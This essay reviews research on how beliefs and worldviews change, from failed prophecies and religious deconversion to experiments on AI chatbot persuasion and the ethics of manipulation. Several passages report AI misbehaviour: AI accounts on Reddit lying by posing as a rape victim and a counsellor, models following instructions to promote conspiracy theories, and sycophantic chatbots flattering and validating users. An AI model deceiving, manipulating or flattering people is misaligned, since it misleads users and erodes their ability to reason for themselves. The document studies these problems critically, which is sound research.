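The evidence about belief is a little less clear. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Charles Laughead said that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Kelly calls Martin's statement a recantation, but she could also have been reinterpreting the prophecy to save it, which is close to what Festinger's theory predicts. Her later career is better evidence for Kelly's view. As "Sister Thedra" she attracted new followers, who would probably have believed whatever she told them about 1954. But the 24 volumes of her teachings that they compiled never describe or defend the prophecy. Kelly found no record that the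 Laugheads formally recanted, but also no record that they promoted the prophecy again.

The researchers had also helped produce the events they described. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, calling him "Brother Henry", and he encouraged this. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his own doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began writing the message about the world being spared. Another observer invented a dream about a flood and pretended to receive messages from aliens. She and a colleague also helped fend off a child welfare investigation into the Laughead family.

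All this should have made it easier for the group to keep its faith, so the collapse is more damaging to Festinger's account. But one badly run case study can't refute cognitive dissonance theory in general.

Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in aliens and psychic messages. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly might have paid more attention to how their commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly had already argued in the article that by Festinger's own standards only belief in the specific prophecy counts. But Gulyas's point matters to anyone hoping to change a worldview, because even evidence this clear ended a belief about one date and left in place the outlook that had produced it. We would expect this from the probability models of resistance if people are surer of the outlook than of the date.

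### The Millerites and other failed prophecies

William Miller, a farmer from New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 21 March 1844. According to Christianity Today's *American Adventism* (1999), more than 50,000 people believed him. When the date passed, Miller admitted his mistake, but one of his followers found verses that seemed to allow for a delay and announced a new date, 22 October. Excitement revived, and there seemed to be more believers than ever. So far, this revival of belief after a failed prediction fits the pattern that Festinger and his colleagues described.

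Miller's movement did not survive the second failure. Most of his followers were completely disillusioned, and many became bitter towards him. Some joined the Shakers, a Christian sect, and *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers*, an Adventist history, records that others returned to their former churches. These people had given up the prediction but not Christianity, and they had other Christian communities to join. A substantial group stayed together for some years, still expecting Christ to come soon. A tiny group decided that Miller had been right about the date but wrong about the place, because Christ had cleansed a sanctuary in heaven, not the earth. They became the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has millions of members.

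*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that the most common outcome after a failed prophecy is the end of the group, and that survivorship bias has misled the whole field. Groups that survive, such as the Adventists, are much easier to find and study than groups that disappear, which can make it seem that a failed prophecy strengthens a religion. One influential review named five groups as survivors, including Martin's. On Kelly's reading, two of the five had fallen apart at once, one had lost most of its strength, and nobody can verify what became of another.

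Kelly also argues that groups do better after a failed prophecy if they based it on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible rather than one person's revelations. A Millerite could blame Miller's arithmetic and still trust scripture. Martin's followers had only her word for the flood, so they had little left to trust when it didn't come.

Evidence had an unusually good chance of ending belief in these cases, because a dated prophecy is about as easy to check as a religious claim can be, and the believers checked it themselves. Few doctrines face such a test, so the collapse of Martin's group is no reason to expect that an argument would end belief in God.

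### Why people say they left their religion

Most people who leave a religion leave without any dramatic failure. In May 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 8,937 adults, including 2,277 who no longer identified with their childhood religion. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington et al., 2025) reports how many of these leavers rated each possible reason for leaving as extremely or very important.

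| Reason for leaving | Share of leavers |
|---|---|
| Stopped believing the religion's teachings | 46% |
| It wasn't important in their life | 38% |
| Gradually drifted away | 38% |
| Unhappy with its teachings on social and political issues | 34% |
| Scandals involving clergy or religious leaders | 32% |
| Moved to a new community | about 9% |
| Married someone of a different religion | about 8% |

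Belief matters more here than we would expect if religion were only a sign of group membership. But "I stopped believing" explains little by itself, because a person may stop believing after reading a book, after a priest's crime comes to light, or after years of not going to church.

Having another faith to join seems to matter for some people who leave a religion. Among those who moved to a different religion, 48% said feeling called to the new faith was an important reason for leaving the old one, and 45% said the old one had not met their spiritual needs. Those who now had no religion were more likely to mention disbelief (51%).

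Of people who had changed religion, 46% did so before they were 18 and 85% by the age of 30. These figures record when people stopped identifying with a religion or took up a new one, so they don't show how long those people had been doubting.

Most people who still belonged to their childhood religion cited belief in its teachings as a reason for staying (64%), but Jews most often cited its traditions (60%) and sense of community (57%). An argument against a doctrine would not weaken those last two reasons.

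Memory is a problem for all research of this kind. Among people who recalled a mostly positive experience of religion in childhood, 84% still belonged to the religion they were raised in, compared with 24% of those who recalled a mostly negative experience. Bad experiences may well drive people away, but Alper and colleagues point out that people who have left may also look back on their upbringing more harshly. People can also misremember why they left. Someone who drifted away at 16 and read a critical history of the Bible at 20 may later remember the book as the cause.

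### Whether reading and argument played a part

Pew also asked leavers to describe any other important reasons in their own words. In *2025 Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel Wave 170 Survey* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025), 24% wrote about questioning or no longer believing the teachings, 10% about bad experiences with other members, and only 3% about having learned more about the religion's tenets or history. That last figure is probably an underestimate, since a third of leavers left the question blank and others may have felt that their earlier answers covered it.

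Reading and reasoning are more prominent when people tell their stories at length. Wright, Giovanelli and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining deconversion from Christianity*, analysed accounts that 50 former Christians had written for an online community. Their main themes were intellectual and theological concerns, a feeling that God had failed them, and frustration with other Christians. They described being pushed out by problems within the faith much more than being pulled towards something else, and said little about non-Christians drawing them away.

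So arguments did matter to these people, but as they remember it, this was seldom because an opponent won a debate. This may mean that an AI would have difficulty if it tried to argue believers out of their faith, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that answers the questions of someone who already has doubts.

People who write for a forum of former believers are probably more interested in ideas than most people who leave a faith, and they may also learn from each other how a story of leaving should go. Members of the forum studied in *Digital Irreligion* (2019) call these stories "extimonies". Some former Mormons describe putting each troubling question on a mental shelf until one day the shelf breaks under the weight. Wright (2021) used this image in the title of a thesis on their Reddit posts, *The Broken Shelves*. If faith is lost this way, an experiment that measures belief straight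 after a conversation could record no effect from an argument that mattered years later. The image also makes it easy to assume that every old doubt contributed to the loss of faith.

Reading can also lead people into a faith. Samuel Snow was an unbeliever until he was 35 and had worked as an agent for an atheist newspaper. In 1839 he read a copy of Miller's lectures that his brother had bought, and became a Christian. In 1844 he calculated that Christ would return on 22 October.

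Members of violent movements seem to leave more often because they are unhappy with the group than because they reject its ideas. The political scientist Mary Beth Altier and her colleagues studied 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism. Disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, quarrels with leaders or members, dislike of the daily work and burnout drove people out more often than losing belief in the cause. Someone can therefore stop fighting and still hold the ideology, just as a former churchgoer can still believe in God. Memoirs are limited as evidence, because few people write one and those who do have a reputation to repair.

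### Deep canvassing

Case histories almost never include a comparison group. Pew asked stayers why they stayed and leavers why they left, so we don't know how many stayers went through the same scandals and doubts as the leavers. Interviews with leavers have a similar gap. *Deconversion the All or Nothing Fallacy*, an essay based on seven years of research with former Christians, reports that they overwhelmingly thought leaving was worth the heavy personal and social losses. People who thought they would lose too much presumably stayed, so they were not interviewed.

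Researchers can't randomly assign people to lose their religion, but they have run randomized experiments on reducing prejudice. In a Florida study published in 2016, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested deep canvassing, in which canvassers and voters swap personal experiences. The two had earlier helped show that a celebrated study of the method was unreliable. In their own study, 56 canvassers visited 501 voters at home. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers asked some voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to connect it with what transgender people go through. Other voters talked about recycling. The first group's feelings towards transgender people warmed by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale, and the effect lasted at least three months.

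Later experiments found smaller effects. In one, published by Kalla and Broockman in 2020, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants. Adding an exchange of stories to the same conversations made attitudes less hostile by 0.08 standard deviations (2 points if the standard deviation is 25), and the effect lasted at least four months.

This is the best evidence that a story can sometimes succeed where an argument fails, but it concerns feelings about a group and the policies affecting it, and no one had to give up a religious belief or leave a congregation. Deep canvassing did less well in the British political experiments with AI, perhaps because many of the issues involved little prejudice. A chatbot also has no life story to share in return, though it could invent one.

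## What chatbots do to beliefs in ordinary use

Outside experiments, people aren't paid to listen to arguments against their beliefs, and chatbot companies mostly don't want their chatbots to start such arguments. In the best field experiment so far, a chatbot that quietly argued against people's views for eight weeks changed those views about a tenth as much as one open conversation did. Everyday use could also make people surer of what they already believe, because they choose what to ask and chatbots tend to agree with them, but there is much less evidence about this effect.

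### What developers tell their chatbots to do

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone", and it may not tell white lies or mislead people with true statements or selective emphasis. That would rule out describing a real conspiracy to make an imaginary one sound likely. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. This is nearly the same as the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation.

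Anthropic is warier of persuasion that nobody asked for. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The company therefore wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to help people reason for themselves. Claude can still say that a claim is false, and Anthropic considers it dishonest to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy. If the man with the flag asks whether NASA staged the moon landing, Claude should tell him that it didn't, but it has no reason to raise the subject when he asks for help with his taxes.

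The section on honesty gives tarot as an example. When a user asks what a card means, Claude can explain without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice. The user can always ask what Claude thinks of tarot itself. The section does not mention religion, but by the same reasoning, Claude could explain to a Catholic what the Church teaches about the Eucharist without arguing over whether the teaching is true.

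OpenAI's first published rules for its models, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. A later version had a principle called "Seek the truth together". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should help users make their own decisions and should not steer them with an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists rules for models to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. No topic was off limits in itself, so a user could ask for the best case for or against the resurrection. OpenAI still emphasises human autonomy and intellectual freedom in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

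The two companies differ more over who can change the rules. A business that builds a product on Claude may turn off balanced perspectives, for example to let users practise debating, but it may not have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. The later version of OpenAI's Model Spec made "Do not lie" a user-level rule, which developers and users can generally override. Even so, Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that developers were not allowed to present an AI as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda.

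A company's published rules describe how it wants its models to behave, but the models don't always follow them. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, three of them usually did, including one of Anthropic's.

### The missing effects of AI persuasion

Tadepalli looked for signs that AI was helping campaigns and governments persuade people and found almost none, though both have a strong reason to use it if it can out-persuade champion debaters.

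In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans did about 90% of the spending. Republicans lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points, so there was no late swing towards the party with the most AI adverts. This is weak evidence about argument, since an advert can't answer anyone's objections. A party could also lose ground while its adverts were working, because so many other things affect an election.

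Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns give a language model approved material and let it hold thousands of conversations a day. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more.

At these rates, about 170 of every 10,000 voters the campaign targeted would answer, and between 17 and 34 would stay for an hour. If the chatbot moved everyone who answered by 13 points, about as far as AI moved people in the contests with human persuaders, the average among all 10,000 would still move by only 0.2 points, because so few would answer. The few who stayed, however, gave the chatbot far more time than the participants in those contests did.

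Tadepalli's other main example is foreign propaganda. In its first report on influence operations that used its models, OpenAI described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Several had the AI write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report is from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. It also covers only the operations OpenAI caught.

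*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives a similar explanation for the gap. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which may be why AI saves only a quarter to a half even though its arguments cost almost nothing to produce.

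One test outside the laboratory points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch reports that the AI accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of real users. The accounts also lied, posing among other things as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks this makes the test more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. But the forum's members had asked for counterarguments, which most people don't do. The test therefore shows that AI can persuade willing listeners outside a survey, but not how it would find such listeners elsewhere. Linch guesses that AI's overall ability to influence people is somewhere between that of an ordinary person and a typical professional.

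### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Kalla (2026) ran a field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

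Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes toward the policy by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about it, so these people could be persuaded on this policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a conversation like the third group's.

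The effect may have been small because people resisted the hidden arguments, or because they saw very few of them. Few people chat regularly about economic policy. The effect of some early arguments may also have faded before the study ended. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested GPT-4o, most of the effect of a conversation faded within a month.

These explanations have different implications for religion. If people resisted the arguments, believers would probably resist them too. If the subject rarely came up, we can infer little from the result about someone who asks a chatbot about the Bible every evening. Even a tiny effect could matter if the same chatbot favored the same views with everyone, since a shift of one percentage point would be enough to decide a very close election. That concern is behind Anthropic's rule about nudging.

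### Who chooses to be challenged

Most believers at home never start a debunking conversation, and those who do can leave whenever they like. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a feature in the journal *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (less than 1%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI. The figure is second-hand and must depend on how people were invited, but it is consistent with the campaign's 1.7%.

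People who agree to talk with a chatbot about their beliefs are unlikely to be typical. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot that represented the views of one party's supporters, sometimes in unexpected ways. The researchers warn that partisans with entrenched beliefs may be unlikely to seek out such conversations. Fact-checks had the same problem before chatbots, because very few people who read an article went on to read the fact-check that corrected it.

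People may resist persuasion less when they know they are talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they came from another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more. Many people thought an AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

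The result may not extend to beliefs that people care about, because exercising in the evening doesn't put anyone's friendships at risk. When Ballot and colleagues tested conspiracy theories about COVID-19, the AI persuaded people more when they thought it was human. Someone may choose not to argue with an AI because they don't mind losing, or because they have already decided to ignore it.

Users also choose which chatbot to ask, and may prefer one made for people of their own faith or party. Anthropic lets businesses give Claude another name and personality, and the tarot example suggests that Claude could answer questions from within a religious tradition. None of the experiments described so far tested a chatbot that people had picked because it matched their outlook.

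A chatbot that always answers from within a tradition might never give its users a reason to doubt that tradition. But if Levy is right about trust, a chatbot that a church had approved might change a churchgoer's mind where a general-purpose one would fail.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter users or go along with what they already think. The chatbot that drifted towards its opponents' views in Jiang and colleagues' debates is one example. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic, and acknowledged that the model had been validating doubts and fuelling anger. Anthropic tells Claude to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of giving "empty validation".

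A chatbot can strengthen a belief by agreeing with it, without offering an argument. Suppose a woman is 70% sure that a miracle happened at a shrine, and she asks a chatbot, which agrees. She assumes it would agree 90% of the time if the miracle happened and 30% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence should rise to 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.09), or 87.5%. If she asks again the next day and counts the answer as a second opinion, her confidence rises to about 95%.

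Now suppose the chatbot would in fact agree 80% of the time even if there had been no miracle. The first answer should then have raised her belief only to about 72%, and the second should have added almost nothing, because both came from the same tendency to agree. Her mistake is overestimating how often the chatbot would contradict her.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) looked for an effect of sycophancy on opinion and did not find one. Most of the 616 British adults in the study talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. The researchers either told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, told it to maintain the opposite, that feminism had gone too far, or gave it no position. They did not tell it to persuade anyone. Everyone rated feminism before and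 afterwards, from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

People moved towards whichever position the AI was assigned, and moved further when that position was pro-feminist. They also moved in the pro-feminist direction when the AI had no assigned position. A chatbot can therefore shift its users' views in one direction even if nobody instructs it to, which is hard to prevent with a rule against using chatbots to push an agenda.

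A second AI then judged the transcripts for sycophancy, which included softening every disagreement until the user's view went effectively unchallenged. On a test sample, its judgements matched a human coder's about 92% of the time. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic. Sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions changed.

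This is less reassuring than it sounds. If nearly every conversation is sycophantic, there are few others to compare them with, so a real effect would be hard to detect. The researchers also did not vary sycophancy at random, and they measured opinions after a single conversation, whereas the woman with the shrine might ask for reassurance every week for years. Frantzi and colleagues cite earlier research in which sycophantic AI entrenched people's convictions and made them less willing to take responsibility. A better experiment would assign people at random to an agreeable or a frank version of the same chatbot and follow them for months.

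### Whether a warning helps

A short notice can make people harder for AI to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking to an AI, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

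In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if they started near the middle. Some people in the second experiment learned which side the AI would take.

Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In points, the average change without a warning was 8.4, and warnings reduced it by about 2.1, or roughly a quarter. The two figures differ because the researchers converted each comparison to a percentage before averaging. Part of the 8.4 points may also be regression to the mean, which no warning could prevent, so warnings may have removed a larger share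 of the actual persuasion than either figure suggests.

Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. This is a little surprising, because someone who knows that an AI has been told to argue for one side has good reason to discount how convincing it sounds. Either the AI made enough points that people could check, or people did not discount the points they could not check as much as they should have.

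The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. But it does not help people tell honest arguments from dishonest ones, so it might make conspiracy believers resist a debunking chatbot as much as it makes voters resist propaganda. Orchinik and Rand did not test this, and they point out that warnings may work differently when the AI is correcting a factual belief. They also did not test whether people still heed a warning after seeing it many times.

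### What data could show a change in worldviews

Chatbot companies have records of a vast number of conversations, but those records alone can't show whether people's worldviews are changing. If the users of a Catholic chatbot are very devout, the chatbot may have strengthened their faith, or devout people may have been more likely to choose it. If more people ask a chatbot about their doubts, more people may be having doubts, or more of those who do may be asking a chatbot instead of a priest.

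Researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly, beginning before they start using a chatbot or switch to a new one, and compare them with similar people who do neither. With the participants' permission, they could link the answers to records of what each person asked the chatbot and which way its replies leaned. The surveys should cover several connected beliefs, how much each matters to the person, and behaviour such as going to church or leaving a conspiracy group.

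Researchers would have to assign chatbots to users at random, as Kalla's experiment did. Companies could help by releasing a less agreeable version of a model to a random set of users first. Outside researchers could then compare the two groups' beliefs a year later.

Such a study would have to be large. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 13,600 people in each (15.7 ÷ 0.034²) to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one from stealth persuasion. Asking about the beliefs beforehand reduces the number, because researchers can then adjust for where each person started. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 4,900 people per group would be enough. That is more than Kalla recruited in total, but very few for a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

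## Whether it is right to argue someone out of a worldview

Philosophers usually see nothing wrong with offering someone honest reasons to change their mind, even about their religion. They disagree about whether it is right to do so when the person hasn't asked, and whether a good enough result could justify deceiving them. AI makes both questions harder, because one system can argue with millions of people and give each of them more claims than they can check.

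### The case for arguing

One reason to argue with someone is that it treats them as able to think. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) imagines a professor, David, who stops at a diner on his way to lecture on vaccine misinformation. His pregnant waitress, Rebecca, tells him she won't vaccinate her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready but says nothing, because he assumes she couldn't weigh it properly. Galley thinks this silence is disrespectful, because David is about to offer the same evidence to his audience but treats Rebecca as someone to manage rather than reason with. Galley argues that David should assume she has made a mistake, such as relying on poor sources, which she could correct as well as anyone.

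This gives David less of a duty to argue than it may seem. Galley objects only to staying silent out of distrust in the other person's ability to reason, so David may keep quiet because he is tired or wants to drink his coffee. Likewise, a chatbot that doesn't mention the moon landing while helping a man with his taxes is not treating him as unable to reason.

Another reason is that people generally want their beliefs to be true. The man who thinks NASA faked the landing is making a claim about what happened in 1969. He would presumably want to know if he was wrong, so good evidence helps him with something he already cares about. This reason is weaker for someone who values a doctrine mainly for the way of life that goes with it. Even people who want the truth may not want to hear it at that moment or from a stranger.

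False beliefs can also harm people who don't hold them. Rebecca's child could catch measles and has no say. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, but as Cholbi (2016) notes, he accepted reasoning with people and persuading them for their own good. So on Mill's view, we may argue with someone whose belief harms only himself, and harm to others gives us reason to argue harder.

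Arguing people out of a worldview is riskier when a government does it. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider thinks a democratic state must let people express hateful views but should also rebut those views and try to win citizens over to its own values. Fox (2016) replies that Brettschneider pays too little attention to the danger of non-rational persuasion. A state that is sure of its cause may use non-rational methods as well as reasons.

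The harm usually comes from a particular belief rather than a whole worldview. Someone could convince a mother who distrusts the government that the measles vaccine is safe, and if she then had her child vaccinated, the child would be just as well protected whether or not she still distrusted the government.

### How giving reasons can be disrespectful

Tsai, in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), argues that a person can offer nothing but good reasons and still treat someone badly. In Tsai's main example, Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy, and she has a month to decide. Her father, Peter, thinks she will choose badly. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, job placement figures and much else, all meant to steer her towards law, and he has no intention of letting her change his mind. Tsai holds that Peter's behaviour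 is paternalistic because it meets three conditions:

- He acts because he doubts that Claire can gather and weigh the evidence about her own good.
- He lets her see that he doubts it.
- He intrudes on her thinking before she has had the chance to work through the question herself.

Peter may be right about law, and Claire may come to agree with him, but the decision will be less her own than if he had waited.

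Galley replies that all three conditions come in degrees. Anyone who tries to persuade someone must think that person has missed something, or there would be no point in trying. Peter could have mentioned one article that Claire might not have seen, acknowledged that the choice was hers, and listened to her reasons for preferring philosophy. Galley thinks Peter's behaviour is objectionable largely because he refuses to listen. Another reply, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be disrespectful, but holds that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. On this view, whether Claire wanted the advice is especially important.

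Whether it is right to argue with someone also depends on the arguer's relationship to them. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, imagine a woman who has just learned she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. A close friend might offer an opinion without being asked, but an acquaintance with equally good arguments lacks the standing to press them on her. Mitchell and Douglas add that arguing too late can be more insulting than arguing too early, because it suggests she has already decided badly.

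The debunking experiments mostly avoid these objections, since participants volunteered and described their own theories. They are weaker on listening, because the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade and nothing a participant said could change that instruction. Tomaino's participants saw little point in arguing back at an AI for much the same reason. A more respectful chatbot would be able to concede a good point and even change its conclusion. But it would also have to resist mere insistence, and the chatbot in Jiang and colleagues' debates drifted towards its opponents' views.

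Tsai's example also fits a loss of faith better than a dispute about the moon landing. A churchgoer who mentions a doubt may want to spend months thinking it over. If a chatbot responds with the entire case against Christianity, it treats her as Peter treated Claire.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

All these philosophers assume that the persuader is honest. On Mitchell and Douglas's account, one person rationally persuades another by giving them only reasons, and the other person recognises those reasons and changes their mind because of them. The persuader must intend all of this. A reason here is a fact that actually counts in favour of the conclusion, so invented evidence can't be one, even if the listener reasonably believes it.

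Philosophers have found manipulation harder to define. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence that exploits weak points in how a person makes decisions. People who discover that someone has manipulated them feel "played", because they didn't understand at the time why they were acting as they did. Rational persuasion is open, so the person can take it into account.

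The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that much manipulation is open. A father who tells his son that leaving the church will break his mother's heart is hiding nothing. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones, but this is hard to accept because guilt trips work well in the open.

The philosopher Robert Noggle deals with such cases in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020). He argues that a manipulator always gets the other person to make a mistake, either by putting them in a state of mind that doesn't suit the situation or by making them give a reason the wrong weight. The son may be right to care about his mother's feelings, but they aren't evidence about whether God exists. Noggle's account also allows appeals to emotions that suit the situation. If smoking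 warrants fear, a frightening picture of a smoker's lungs need not be manipulative.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adapts these ideas to AI. It defines a model's output as manipulative if it is likely to influence people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves. Unlike Mitchell and Douglas's definition, this one doesn't require us to decide whether a language model can intend anything.

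El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. Rational persuasion can have a bad outcome, as when someone gives a babysitter good reasons to feed a child a healthy meal and neither of them knows that the child is allergic to it. A debunking chatbot that lied would do the reverse, using a bad process to leave people with a true belief. In practice, good and bad processes often occur together, as when a fitness coach cites medical research and also makes the client ashamed of their body.

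An arguer can mislead someone by saying only true things. Mitchell and Douglas describe Daphne, who knows that the corner shop is closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She truthfully tells him that it normally opens at this time, that the sign in the window says so, and that nobody has mentioned a closure. Mitchell and Douglas classify this as wrongful rational persuasion, while on Noggle's account it looks like manipulation, because Daphne is leading Charles into a mistake. Either way, she has wronged him. An AI misleads people in the same way when it describes real conspiracies to make an imaginary one sound likely.

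### Too many true claims to check

Now suppose that every claim and the conclusion are true, but there are too many claims to check. In the contests with human persuaders, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a 14-minute conversation. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 74 minutes.

*Toxic online environments* (2024), a reply to Mitchell and Douglas, raises a similar problem. A reader who finds reasons for and against a diet, and can't judge how strong they are, may side with whichever set they saw first. This would still be rational persuasion under Mitchell and Douglas's conditions, even though the strength of the reasons didn't affect which side the reader took.

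A claim isn't manipulative just because someone can't check it. Patients can rarely check what a doctor says about a drug, and most people accept that the earth is billions of years old without being able to date a rock, because they rely on sources they have some reason to trust. The reason for including the claims matters more. If each one answers something the person asked, a long conversation may simply be thorough. But if a developer has found that the quantity of claims persuades people, and trains a model to supply it, the model is exploiting a habit of treating a long list as a strong case. Few people would notice this, so it meets Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, and on Noggle's account people are giving the length of the list more weight than it deserves.

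A developer could avoid the problem without making the AI much less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to short messages at human speed, its effect fell by about four points, but it was still as persuasive as coached champion debaters. A chatbot could offer its three best points, say where each comes from, and wait for the person to ask for more. It should also mention the strongest evidence on the other side. The person would then have a real chance to inspect the reasons, though the chatbot would change fewer minds.

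### Interfering with people's thinking for their own good

Some philosophers think that respect for people's own judgement can go too far, because their judgement is often poor. Epistemic paternalism means interfering with how people inquire into a question, without consulting them, so that they end up better informed. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991. In one of his examples, a judge may keep the jury from hearing about a defendant's past crimes because jurors would probably give them too much weight.

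Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends the practice in his book *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). He argues that we can't rely on people to correct their own biases, because they are overconfident and tend to think only others need correcting. He accepts interference only if the evidence makes it highly likely that everyone affected will be better informed, and there are no moral or practical reasons against it.

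These conditions might allow a social network to show an unrequested correction beneath a false claim about vaccines. The conditions would be much harder to meet for a whole worldview. Nobody can show that a believer would be better informed as an atheist, or an atheist as a believer, without first settling whether God exists. Secret persuasion would also face moral objections that a visible correction would not.

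The philosopher Emma Bullock doubts that there is a separate case for epistemic paternalism. If being better informed is good for people because it makes their lives go better, then informing them for their own good is ordinary paternalism and needs the same justification. If knowledge is valuable in itself, it is hard to see why a small gain in it should justify interfering. Bondy (2024) is more sympathetic, and answers a challenge to the claim that epistemic paternalism can be justified. He also argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic. For example, when Peter gives Claire statistics, he leaves her free to choose philosophy but interferes with how she thinks about it.

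Ahlstrom-Vij starts from the premise that people are too overconfident to correct themselves, but if so, the people who would correct them are too. The jury rule is tolerable partly because lawyers can contest it in public and appeal against it. People couldn't contest a chatbot steering its users if they didn't know it was happening.

### What stubborn people do for everyone else

A community may benefit from having some members who are hard to persuade. Flores defends what psychologists call identity-protective reasoning, in which people examine evidence against a belief more critically, or look harder for other explanations of it, because the belief is tied to a group they belong to. She regards this as insurance against misleading evidence. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers, other scientists ridiculed them, because the evidence then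 suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in stomach acid. They were right, and medicine would have taken longer to find out if everyone had followed that evidence.

Flores sets conditions on this defence. Evidence must be able to bear on the dispute. The groups must share what they find, listen to each other, use reasonable methods, and give up their view if the evidence against it becomes strong enough. The defence does not cover a sect that forbids its members to read outside criticism.

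She also cites a logic puzzle that only 9% of people solve alone. In one experiment, every group whose members had all started with wrong answers found the right one by discussing the puzzle. This is good evidence that discussion helps, but it doesn't show that group loyalty does.

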